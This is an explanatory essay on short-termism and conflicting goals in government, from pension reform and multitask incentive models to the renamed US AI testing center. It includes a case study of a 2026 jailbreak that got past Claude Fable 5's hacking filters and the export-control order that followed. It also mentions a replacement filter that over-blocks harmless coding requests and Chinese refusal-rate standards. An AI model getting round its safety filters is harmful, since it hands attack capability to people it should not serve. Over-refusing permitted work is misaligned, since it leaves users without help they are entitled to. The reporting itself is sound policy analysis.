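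Thatcher had the largest majority and probably the safest position of the three governments' leaders, so fear of voters can't explain why Britain put off the costs of pension reform. *The Politics of When* (Jacobs, 2008) attributes the delay to organized groups' ability to shift costs onto others. Thatcher first proposed a costly move to private pensions that would have saved the state £26 billion a year by 2033. Employers with their own pension plans would immediately have paid 3 percentage points more in payroll tax, and they objected. Because her government could pass almost anything, these employers had a cheaper option, which was to let future pensioners bear the cost.

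Nobody in Washington could push the cost onto someone else. Business groups wanted to cut future benefits, while unions and many Democrats wanted money from general taxes, which fall more heavily on business and the rich. Each side could block the other, and both feared what would happen if they did nothing, so they accepted higher payroll taxes that neither wanted. Ontario and Quebec reached a similar stalemate in Canada. Veto players usually make new laws harder to pass, but here they made it harder to shift the cost to others.

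*Governing for the Long Term* (Jacobs, 2011) identifies three conditions for adopting policies with distant benefits. Politicians need some protection from angry voters, they need to believe that the policy will deliver its benefits, and powerful groups must not have an easier way to protect themselves. A looming shortage of cash helped protect politicians from voters in the United States, and a divided opposition helped in Canada.

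AI safeguards would probably have more trouble with the last two hurdles than pensions did. An actuary can count the people who will turn 65 in 2045, because they are already alive, whereas AI forecasters have missed some developments by decades. The future victims of an AI accident don't know who they are, so they can't organize as pensioners do. And AI developers can leave much of the cost of an accident to the public unless the law makes them pay. On Jacobs's theory, support for early safeguards is more likely to come from banks, insurers and hospitals, which are organized and can expect to bear some of the losses.

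### Do companies look further ahead?

Companies face short-term pressure too. Listed companies in many countries report their profits every quarter, and their share price can fall the same day if they miss a target. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed more than 400 financial executives for a 2005 paper. About 80% said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target, and more than half said they would delay a new project even if that cost the company some value.

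Requiring companies to report less often may not help much. Britain required quarterly updates from 2007 to 2014, and a later study of British companies found that neither introducing nor dropping the requirement had much effect on investment. Investors and pay packages create pressure for short-term results, as do reporting schedules.

A startup that must raise money every year or two can have an even shorter horizon. If it has cash for twelve months, a safety test that delays its product by three months uses up a quarter of the time it has left to impress investors. Its founders may care a great deal about the 2040s and still decide they don't have time for the test.

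Other firms can wait years for results. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, and the company has lost more than $60 billion on virtual and augmented reality since 2020, despite complaints from shareholders. An electricity company that builds a plant to last forty years has to think about demand in the 2060s. But companies that plan far ahead don't necessarily serve the public. A founder with complete control can spend decades pursuing a bad idea, and even a very patient company may ignore harms that fall on other people.

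### Institutions meant to lengthen the horizon

The usual remedy for time inconsistency is to give a decision to someone who doesn't face the same temptation. Many countries have made their central banks independent for this reason. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found in 1993 that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation, with no measurable loss of growth. Countries that dislike inflation may also be more willing to create independent banks, so the comparison doesn't prove that independence lowered inflation. A cleaner test came in May 1997, when a new British government unexpectedly gave the Bank of England control of interest rates. Within weeks, before the bank had time to do much, the long-term inflation that financial markets expected fell by around half a percentage point.

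An independent AI regulator would be harder to hold to its task than a central bank. Anyone can check whether inflation is close to 2%, but no single number shows whether AI is safe enough, and the regulator would probably have several conflicting goals. Independence also protects officials who make mistakes.

Some countries have appointed officials to speak for people who are too young to vote or not yet born. Israel's commissioner for future generations, a post created in 2001, could delay bills by asking for time to examine them. Members of parliament disliked this, chose no successor when the first commissioner's term ended in 2006, and later abolished the post. Hungary gave a similar ombudsman substantial powers of investigation in 2007, then reduced the post to a deputy's position under its new constitution in 2012.

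Wales's future generations commissioner, a post created by a 2015 law, can advise and review public bodies but can't overrule them. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, campaigned against a new motorway near Newport, and the Welsh government rejected it in 2019 although a planning inspector had recommended it. The first minister, Mark Drakeford, cited the cost as well as the environment, so he might have rejected the road without her campaign, though the case is often given as proof that the post works. There are too few cases to be sure, but governments seem to tolerate these officials more easily when they can ignore their advice.

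Government savings funds provide clearer evidence. Alberta began saving 30% of its oil and gas revenue in 1976, halved the share a few years later and stopped regular payments in 1987, after oil prices fell. Norway has done much better. Since 2001 its governments have aimed to spend only the expected return on the country's oil fund, now worth around $2 trillion. A simple majority in parliament could abandon this rule, so Norway's restraint depends more on agreement between the parties than on law.

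Canada's pension reform has stronger legal protection. An independent board invests the surplus, which had grown to more than C$700 billion by 2025, and major changes to the plan need the consent of at least seven of the ten provinces, together representing two-thirds of the population. Such protection may also make voters more willing to pay. In follow-up studies, Jacobs and Matthews found that Americans were more willing to accept higher taxes for education and the environment if the money went into a trust fund legally reserved for that purpose.

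A government could fund an AI testing institute in the same way, with ten years of money that the next government couldn't easily take back. Fixing the tests for ten years as well would be unwise, since most would be out of date long before the money ran out.

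## How do conflicting goals slow public institutions?

An AI testing institute with ten years of guaranteed funding could plan ahead more easily, but it might still have conflicting goals. Legislators may want it to prevent accidents, help domestic companies grow and keep the country ahead of its rivals, and progress on one of these goals can set back another. Staff then lose time arguing about priorities or waiting for a superior to decide, even if nobody involved is short-sighted.

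### The licensing office and the hamburger restaurant

The political scientist James Q. Wilson, in *What Government Agencies Do and Why They Do It* (1989), compared a driver's license office in Watertown, Massachusetts, with a nearby McDonald's. Drivers could wait 45 minutes for a simple transaction, while the lines at McDonald's moved quickly. The McDonald's operations manual ran to 600 pages and specified the order in which workers flipped hamburgers, so red tape doesn't explain the difference.

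A restaurant manager who shortens the line sells more food and can estimate how much money another worker would bring in, but a licensing office earns nothing from a shorter line. If the Watertown licensing office shortens its line, drivers may even switch from the Boston office until the Watertown line is as long as before.

Legislatures, courts and interest groups set a public agency's goals, and they often disagree. If a welfare office pays every claim within 24 hours, it will almost certainly pay some people who don't qualify, which pleases one senator and annoys another. Wilson points out that there is no objective standard for how much accuracy to give up for speed. Companies have several aims too, but a carmaker can at least estimate what low costs and a good safety record are each worth in profit. He also argues that conflicts between an agency's goals push decisions up to senior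 managers, since a junior official who serves one goal at the expense of another can get into trouble.

### How a reward for one task can harm another

Politicians often try to speed up an agency by rewarding quick results. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) use a dispute about teachers' pay to explain why this can backfire. If a school pays teachers based on test scores, they may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

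Suppose an official divides the week between processing applications and searching them for hidden dangers. The agency can count finished applications, but it can't count the accidents that a careful search prevented. The official gets a points for each hour on applications, from bonuses and praise, and p points for each hour of searching, purely from professional pride. If A and S are the hours spent on each, let

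cost of effort = ½A² + ½S² + ½AS.

The last term means that time spent on one task makes the other more tiring. The official adds hours to each task until one more hour costs as much as it brings in:

a = A + ½S and p = S + ½A.

The table keeps p at 30 and raises the reward for processing applications. It measures the public's benefit as √(A × S), which is zero if the official neglects either task completely.

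| Points per hour on applications | Hours on applications | Hours searching | Benefit to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 20 | 20.0 |
| 36 | 28 | 16 | 21.2 |
| 48 | 44 | 8 | 18.8 |
| 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

A small bonus helps because the official works longer in total. A large bonus does harm because it leaves the official too busy with applications to search, even though the official takes as much pride in searching as before. If processing applications made searching easier instead, the last term would be negative and a bonus would increase both kinds of work.

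Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a worker who is willing to work a certain number of hours for a fixed salary and doesn't mind how they are divided between a task that can be measured and one that can't. The employer can ask for the best division. But any bonus for the measured task, however small, makes the worker spend all the time on it, so if the unmeasured task is essential, a fixed salary is best. This may be why homeowners seldom offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common. Builders rushing to earn the bonus might be less careful or courteous, which homeowners can't easily measure.

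Flat salaries may protect work that nobody can measure, even though they make public offices look lazy. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving one worker the easily measured tasks, with strong rewards for doing them, and giving another worker the rest. An agency could have one office process applications and another investigate dangers, though sometimes only the person who reads an application closely will notice the danger.

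### Too many masters

Agencies also tend to have several principals, the economists' term for the people an agent works for. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission reported that leaders of the new Department of Homeland Security had to appear before 88 congressional committees and subcommittees.

In *The Making of Economic Policy* (1996), the economist Avinash Dixit extended the multitask model to agencies with several principals. As *Principles versus principal* summarizes the result, each principal encourages only the tasks it cares about and counters the rewards that the others offer. Suppose a trade committee gives an agency 10 points for each hour spent on applications and takes away 8 for each hour spent searching, while a safety committee does the reverse. The agency then gains only 2 points an hour from either task, so it has little incentive to work hard, even though both committees want it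 to.

In the simplest version of the model, the share of a task's benefit that reaches the agent as a reward is

1 ÷ (1 + nR),

where n is the number of principals. R is larger when the agent dislikes risk, when results are hard to measure and when effort responds little to rewards. If R is 0.5, the share is 67% with one principal, 40% with three and 29% with five.

Several principals may also monitor the agent poorly. In Gailmard's model in *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, one committee's investigation informs all the others, so each has a reason to leave the work to someone else. But a second principal can help if the first is badly biased. If an industry ministry wants to approve everything, giving the health ministry a say may improve decisions even if it slows them down.

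### Promoting an industry while policing it

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission had to both encourage a nuclear power industry and keep it safe. Progress on the first goal was easier to see because reactors can be counted. The commission's reactor developers also controlled the money for safety research. In hearings that began in 1972, some of the commission's own researchers testified that they doubted the evidence that reactors' emergency cooling systems would work. Congress split the commission in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety, and another agency, later part of the Department of Energy, took over research and promotion.

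Many of the same people kept working on safety, and some old habits lasted. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that the promotional outlook still influenced the NRC. The NRC then tightened its rules, and critics began to accuse it of excessive caution. It approved no new power reactor for construction between 1979 and 2012, although electricity companies had started canceling orders before the accident, so the split doesn't fully explain the gap. Bernheim and Whinston (1986) mention a general version of this complaint, that agencies follow narrow mandates and neglect goals that belong to other regulators. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission so that regulation wouldn't unnecessarily limit nuclear power, which restored a little of the promotional role Congress had removed fifty years earlier.

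The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also had to promote the industry it regulated. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board, and critics accused the FAA of going easy on a fast-growing airline. Congress removed the promotional duty that October. But according to the congressional report on the bill, Congress didn't intend to change the FAA's organization or functions, only to address any public perception of a conflict.

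After Congress changed the FAA's duties in 1996, the agency still relied on manufacturers' employees for much of the work of certifying aircraft. Most of the people who understood a new Boeing plane worked for Boeing, and Boeing employees did a lot of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of those planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A House committee concluded in 2020 that FAA managers had overruled their own experts at Boeing's urging. Flying on US airlines became much safer after 1996, but flying became safer in most of the world, so the change in the FAA's duties probably deserves little of the credit.

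### The testing center with three names

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its job was to study AI risks and offer guidance on reducing them, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

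The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* gives the center duties that can conflict. The center is to test AI models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, but also to serve as the industry's main contact in government. Abroad, it is to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology and secure US dominance of international AI standards. If its testers find a serious danger in an American model, that finding gives foreign governments a reason to regulate the model.

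Carvao (2025), of the Harvard Kennedy School, saw the new name as a turn away from reducing long-term risks and toward speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, reported the more hopeful view that the core mission would continue. The center has kept testing, and in May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release (Digital Watch, *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*). But giving an agency promotional duties can weaken its safety work even if its original duties remain.

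By October 2026 the center had a third name. According to Lawler (2026), in *Trump, CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, the change was part of an effort by President Trump and technology executives to improve AI's image. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists nearly the same duties as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI."

The center's leadership has changed more than its duties. Collin Burns left the top job after less than a week that April, according to a Washington Post report relayed in the Ukrainian article *Trump's New AI "Czar" Has Already Resigned* (Syzov, 2026). Sources told the Post that officials pushed Burns out over past work at Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, according to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three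 months* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarizes a report in The Information that Lutnick had meanwhile invited two White House officials to help manage the center. In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to those two. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Trump also named an AI czar that month to coordinate efforts across the government. Yet NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated at the end of September, describes the center as reporting directly to NIST's director and having seventeen tasks from Trump's AI Action Plan.

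If the move puts one person clearly in charge, it could strengthen the center's incentives and speed up its decisions, according to Dixit's model. But staff working in the White House may find it harder to publish results that embarrass the president.

The rest of the government has mixed goals too. The Commerce Department has let companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips, saying this would promote "American AI dominance." The Defense Department, which wants a military advantage, is a customer of companies whose models the center tests. In July 2025, it awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Security can still temporarily override growth. Syzov reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, then lifted the ban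 by the end of the month.

### Europe and China

EU officials want to protect people from AI without losing the industry to other countries. *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026) relays a New York Times account of a September 2026 meeting held by European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen. One adviser presented AI's economic benefits, and others presented its dangers. The commissioners then asked whether tougher rules would cost Europe too much if nobody else followed, and they had not reached a conclusion by late September. French president Emmanuel Macron had warned in 2025 that Europe could end up with the best regulations in the world and nothing to regulate.

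The same conflict affected the 2023 fight over general-purpose models and the later Digital Omnibus, which delayed the AI Act's high-risk duties. It may also affect staffing. Parekh reports that the Commission's AI safety unit has about 40 people, and that the Commission appointed its scientific panel on frontier models only in June 2026, almost two years after the Act entered into force. Protection and competitiveness don't always conflict, though. A hospital may buy an AI system sooner if it trusts the tests.

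China's leaders want to develop AI quickly and keep political control over its output. In April 2023 the internet regulator published draft rules that would have made companies guarantee the accuracy of their training data. By July, seven agencies had agreed on a softer version that asked companies to take effective steps to improve accuracy and exempted systems they didn't offer to the public. It still required content to reflect "socialist core values." The Chinese government also had conflicting goals, but it reached a compromise in three months, without an elected legislature or a free press to slow it down.

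A Chinese technical standard from 2024 shows one way to balance two goals. A chatbot must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions but no more than 5% of a set of acceptable ones. The second limit discourages companies from passing the first test with a chatbot that refuses everything. But these tests mostly check what a chatbot says, and a company that works hard to pass them may have less time to find out whether its model could escape human control.

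### Companies that want rules and race anyway

AI companies and governments both want to avoid a catastrophe. But a developer that spends two extra months on testing loses sales, while most of the benefit may go to people who never use its product. So the developer will usually want less testing than the public would choose.

Companies can lobby governments when their goals differ. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate influence, estimated in 2025 that digital companies were spending €151 million a year on lobbying the EU, up from €113 million in 2023. Lobbyists also supply briefings and draft amendments, which are especially useful to legislators with no technical staff. But AI companies don't all want the same laws. In the United States, investors and an OpenAI co-founder have backed a political fund that opposes strict state laws, while Anthropic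 gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards.

Governments also depend on the companies for knowledge. Developers take part in the US center's testing voluntarily, so its staff have a reason not to upset them. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) puts the center's budget at about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion the Food and Drug Administration spends on overseeing drugs. Many of the people best able to test frontier models have worked at the companies that build them. Hiring them risks favoritism toward a former employer, but if the government turns them away, as it reportedly did with Burns, it may have to rely even more on what the companies choose to tell it.

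Some companies ask for regulation while racing to release more powerful models. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful models. A month later Time published a 2022 document in which OpenAI urged EU officials not to treat its general-purpose models as high-risk.

A company can sincerely want a rule that binds everyone and still refuse to slow down alone, because doing so would put it behind its rivals. But a company risks little by asking for regulation when a legislature is unlikely to pass any. Support for a specific bill is better evidence of sincerity, especially if the bill would force the company to change. Anthropic endorsed California's AI transparency law in 2025, though it already did much of what the law required. Syzov reports that in July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called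 for an independent standards body modeled on FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator. Such a body would have plenty of expertise, but its members would have an interest in keeping the rules easy to meet.

### Are conflicting goals a defect?

People want both cheap electricity and safe reactors, and both useful AI and protection from it. Democratic governments are supposed to reconcile these wishes. Wilson similarly argues that most of the red tape that frustrates the public comes from legislatures and other outsiders, and that the officials who follow these rules often dislike them too. Requiring an agency to advertise every contract wastes time, but it makes it harder for officials to give the work to friends. An agency with only one goal can act faster partly because it can ignore the harm its decisions do to others.

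This is a good reason to have several goals in government, but a weaker reason to give them all to one office. Voters can see who voted for it when a legislature gives up some safety for growth, but if a testing center makes the same choice by delaying a report, nobody outside may find out. An industry ministry, an army and a few AI companies could also reach a compromise that suits them all but exposes everyone else to serious risk.

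Kornbluh proposes a separate agency with a clear safety and security mandate and its own funding source. Congress would also set firm deadlines for the agency and write default rules that would take effect automatically if it missed them. A default rule could be badly written or out of date, but disagreement among officials would not delay regulation past the deadline.

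## When have governments moved quickly, and at what cost?

Public bodies with many goals and many vetoes can still act within weeks or hours when something goes badly wrong. Since 2008, governments have acted this quickly to rescue banks, buy vaccines, steady the stock market and regulate chatbots. In June 2026, the US government made a company take two AI models offline about a day after the treasury secretary heard of a problem with one of them.

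### The 2008 bank rescue

The investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on September 15, 2008. The next day the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, agreed to lend up to $85 billion to the insurer AIG in return for almost 80% of the company. The Fed didn't need a new law, because a 1932 clause already let it make emergency loans outside the banking system.

Rescuing the banks did need a new law. On September 20 Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson sent Congress a three-page proposal asking for $700 billion to buy bad mortgage assets. It said no court or agency could review his decisions. The House rejected a longer version on September 29, by 228 votes to 205, and the Dow Jones index fell 7% that day. The Senate passed a revised bill on October 1, the House passed it on October 3, and President George W. Bush signed it that afternoon. Congress had removed the ban on court review, split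 the money into installments and created a special inspector general.

Three veto players agreed on an enormous program in 13 days, a month before an election. Their plan proved too slow, because pricing thousands of complicated assets would have taken months. On October 13 Paulson called the heads of nine large banks to the Treasury and pressed them to take $125 billion in exchange for shares. The law was worded broadly enough to allow this, and to let Bush lend some of the money to General Motors and Chrysler that December, after a separate rescue for carmakers had failed in the Senate. Taxpayers made a profit on the banks, but the whole program cost about $31 billion after repayments.

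### Operation Warp Speed

The Trump administration announced Operation Warp Speed on May 15, 2020. Its goal was 300 million doses of a COVID-19 vaccine, with the first ready by January 2021. Companies normally wait for trial results before paying for large-scale production. The government paid them to make doses while the trials were still running, and it backed six vaccines in case some failed. If a vaccine didn't work, taxpayers would lose the money spent on its doses, but no one would have to take a vaccine that hadn't finished its main trial.

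A 2004 law let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorize a product in an emergency before full approval. On December 11, 2020, the FDA authorized the Covid-19 vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech, 210 days after the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, its program to speed up vaccine development. It authorized Moderna's vaccine a week later. The previous record for developing a vaccine was about four years, for mumps in the 1960s. By the end of 2020 the program had committed roughly $18 billion.

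Operation Warp Speed was only part of the reason COVID-19 vaccines were developed so quickly. Scientists had already spent years working on related coronaviruses and the new type of vaccine. Pfizer paid for its own trials, although it had a $1.95 billion advance order from the government. Delivery was much slower than development. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of December, but only about 2.8 million had received a first dose by then. States had to organize the injections, and Congress didn't give them most of the money to do so until the last week of the year.

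### One crash, two responses

In the flash crash on the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Some shares briefly traded for a penny and others for $100,000.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved a first response on June 10, 35 days later. If the price of a large company's shares moved by 10% within five minutes, every exchange had to stop trading them for five minutes. Under a 1934 law, exchanges write their own trading rules and the SEC approves them, so Congress didn't have to vote. Exchanges had also had similar circuit breakers for the whole market since 1988, though prices hadn't fallen far enough on May 6 to trigger them.

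The new rule was crude. Six days after the SEC approved it, a mistaken trade caused it to halt trading in Washington Post Company shares. But the rule was only a six-month trial, and in 2012 the SEC approved a better system that blocks trades at prices too far from recent ones.

The SEC also wanted a single record of every order in the US stock and options markets, because its staff needed almost five months to reconstruct what happened in that half hour. It proposed this consolidated audit trail in May 2010, before it approved the circuit breakers, and adopted the rule in July 2012. The exchanges then had to write a joint plan with FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator. The exchanges were competitors, and they argued over the design and who would pay. The SEC approved their plan in November 2016. The first contractor missed its deadlines, and the exchanges replaced it in 2019. Brokers began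 reporting in June 2020, ten years after the proposal.

A national database is much harder to build than a five-minute pause, so the need for agreement can't explain the whole difference. Still, this comparison is better than most because both cases involved the same crash and the same regulator.

### China's rules for chatbots

China's internet regulator published its draft rules on generative AI on April 11, 2023, a little over four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and took comments for a month. Seven agencies agreed on a softer version in July, and it took effect on August 15, 126 days after the draft. On August 31, Baidu and several other companies opened their chatbots to the public with official approval.

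The agencies relied on existing laws about cybersecurity, data security and personal information, so they didn't need the legislature to pass a new one. They could also copy from two earlier sets of rules, one on recommendation algorithms (2022) and one on deepfakes (January 2023). Companies were already registering algorithms and submitting to security reviews under those rules, and the new measures extended both duties to chatbots. If we count this earlier work, China's response took more than four months, just as the EU's took longer than its final negotiations.

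### Two AI models offline in a day

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They share one underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable, the public version, had filters that blocked most requests related to hacking. Mythos had fewer filters and went only to selected organizations that would use it for defense.

The government had just chosen a voluntary approach to such models. In *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026), an order signed on June 2, President Trump asked officials to design a framework for developers to share advanced models up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. He also specified that nothing in the section on this framework authorized mandatory licensing.

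Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, or a way around Fable's filters. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on June 11 during a call with the White House about something else. Officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two spoke that day. At least five other companies also called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon's warning may have been only the final prompt, since the National Security Agency had reportedly wanted emergency export controls before Fable came out. Officials were uneasy about how many organizations had access to Mythos, including a South Korean telecommunications company that they suspected of ties to China.

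On the morning of Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that at 1 p.m. they gave it 90 minutes to comply. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a license before any foreign person in any country, including foreign citizens on Anthropic's staff, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which of its users were foreign, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

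Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, identifies the two powers that Lutnick cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A regulation also lets the department require a license when a product might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The department can impose this requirement through a private letter to one company, which officials call an "is informed" letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the department had already used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, and that they take effect without public notice or comment. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July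 that no interagency review had taken place and that the law didn't require one.

On June 26 Lutnick let a group of American companies and agencies use Mythos again, and on June 30 he withdrew the controls, 18 days after imposing them. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on procedures for future models, and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. Anthropic also trained a new filter. It reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the filter blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

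### Was the order lawful, necessary and fair?

Many lawyers doubted that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Someone who asks Fable a question gets an answer but not the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The export-control bureau had itself advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law didn't cover it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the military-intelligence regulation covers a defined set of countries, while Lutnick's letter applied to every foreigner, including Canadians and Britons.

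The government could argue that access to a model may give away some of the technology, because a rival can imitate the model by collecting huge numbers of its replies. Rozenshtein thinks the legal basis was at least plausible, because instructions for a cyberattack could count as controlled technology even if the model itself doesn't. No court decided the question. A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23 but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

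The facts are disputed too. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable. A senior official quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us." Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the technique had found only a few minor, known flaws. Anthropic later tested eight other models, and all of them could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report. Newsday reported that more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives asked the government to lift the order. One of the few outsiders who had read Amazon's report told Axios that the response seemed far out of proportion to it.

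The public evidence favors Anthropic on this particular jailbreak, though much of it comes from Anthropic, and the government hasn't published its own. Officials who act on a warning like this also risk more harm by wrongly allowing a model than by wrongly blocking it, because customers lose a blocked model for only a few weeks, while attacks can't be undone. And Anthropic had spent months telling people how dangerous the underlying model was. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a security researcher who said that a company that describes its product as a munition will eventually find a government that believes it.

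It is harder to judge whether the order was fair. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* found no clear reason why the government had singled out one company. An official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to partners whose names it had shared with the government. That weakens the suspicion that the government was retaliating against Anthropic, but OpenAI was responding to a request, while Anthropic faced an order with criminal penalties. GPT-5.6 was due for public release on July 9, after government testing and what Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes as case-by-case negotiation.

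On June 18, two House Democrats and two House Republicans sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions, published by Rep. Liccardo's office as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard, what would persuade it to restore access, and who would decide. These questions would normally have been settled in a published rule before anyone had to shut anything down.

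Other governments noticed how little warning they had received. Trump refused British prime minister Keir Starmer's request for an exemption, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*, and some European lawmakers called American control over access a "kill switch." In the United States, companies came under more pressure to follow the voluntary framework. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't.

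### What the fast cases have in common

| Case | Trigger | Power that already existed | Consents needed | Goal | Money | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank rescue | Lehman's collapse | Emergency loans only | House, Senate, president | Stop a banking panic | $700 billion | 13 days from proposal to law |
| Operation Warp Speed | Pandemic | Emergency authorization of medicines | FDA for each vaccine; Congress for funds | 300 million doses | About $18 billion | 210 days from launch to first vaccine |
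| Circuit breakers | Flash crash | SEC approval of exchange rules | Exchanges and SEC | Pause trading after a 10% move | Very little | 35 days from crash to approval |
| Consolidated audit trail | Flash crash | SEC rulemaking | SEC and all exchanges, jointly | Record every order | Exchanges disputed who would pay | Ten years from proposal to brokers' first reports |
| China's AI measures | ChatGPT and Chinese rivals | Data and cybersecurity laws | Seven agencies | Growth and political control | Very little | 126 days from draft to effect |
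| Order to Anthropic | Reported jailbreak | Export controls | Commerce secretary | Stop foreign access | None | About a day from warning to letter |

Existing legal power seems to matter most for speed. In nearly all the fast cases, officials could act without a new statute. The bank rescue did need one, which passed only after a market crash had frightened legislators who had voted against it. Few people had to agree in the other fast cases. Of those cases, China's measures needed agreement from the most agencies, which had to compromise.

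A clear goal also helps, because staff can tell whether they are succeeding. Everyone working on Operation Warp Speed could count doses. An order to stop foreign access to a model is also clear, but it sets no safety standard for the company to meet before the model can return. Export law was the nearest tool available to officials worried about hacking, but it contains no test of whether a model is safe enough to release. A government that has no suitable power when a crisis comes is likely to stretch one that legislators wrote for something else.

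These cases can't show how often moving quickly works, because they were chosen for their speed. Suppose governments try to move quickly 100 times, manage it in 40 cases and get a good result in 15 of those 40. Someone who collects famous examples will mostly find the 15 and may never hear of the other 85.

America's first COVID-19 tests were one of the failures. In February 2020 the government had emergency powers, expert staff and an obvious goal, but the official test kits were faulty. The emergency declaration also delayed testing, because it meant that other laboratories needed the FDA's permission to use their own tests. The FDA relaxed this requirement on February 29, after the virus had been spreading undetected for weeks. The same emergency power later helped to deliver vaccines by December.

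### What speed costs

People who hurry make more mistakes, but how much a mistake costs also depends on how long it lasts. Suppose a quick decision saves d months, and a good rule would prevent harm worth h in each of them. Hurrying adds e to the chance of a mistake, and a mistaken rule costs c a month for the r months it takes to correct. Hurrying is worthwhile if

h × d > e × c × r.

With h = 10, d = 12, e = 0.2 and c = 15, the left side is 120 and the right side is 3r. Hurrying does more good than harm only if the government corrects its mistakes in less than 40 months. So a government that can reverse its decisions quickly can reasonably act on weaker evidence.

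In March 2020 the FDA authorized the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for some COVID-19 patients, under the same emergency law it later used for the vaccines. It withdrew the authorization 79 days later, after trials showed no benefit. California, by contrast, took 38 years to replace its furniture rule.

Quick decisions can also treat similar companies very differently. The government let Lehman fail one day and rescued AIG the next. Officials said Lehman didn't have enough collateral for a loan, but the economist Laurence Ball later examined the records and concluded that it did. The risk of unequal treatment is greatest when officials write privately to one company, because nobody else can see the standard they applied. Every affected company can read a published rule, and such a rule can also take effect quickly. In November 2026 the same export-control bureau filed a rule on remote access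 to advanced chips on the 16th and brought it into force on the 19th, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), though the bureau had presumably been working on it for much longer.

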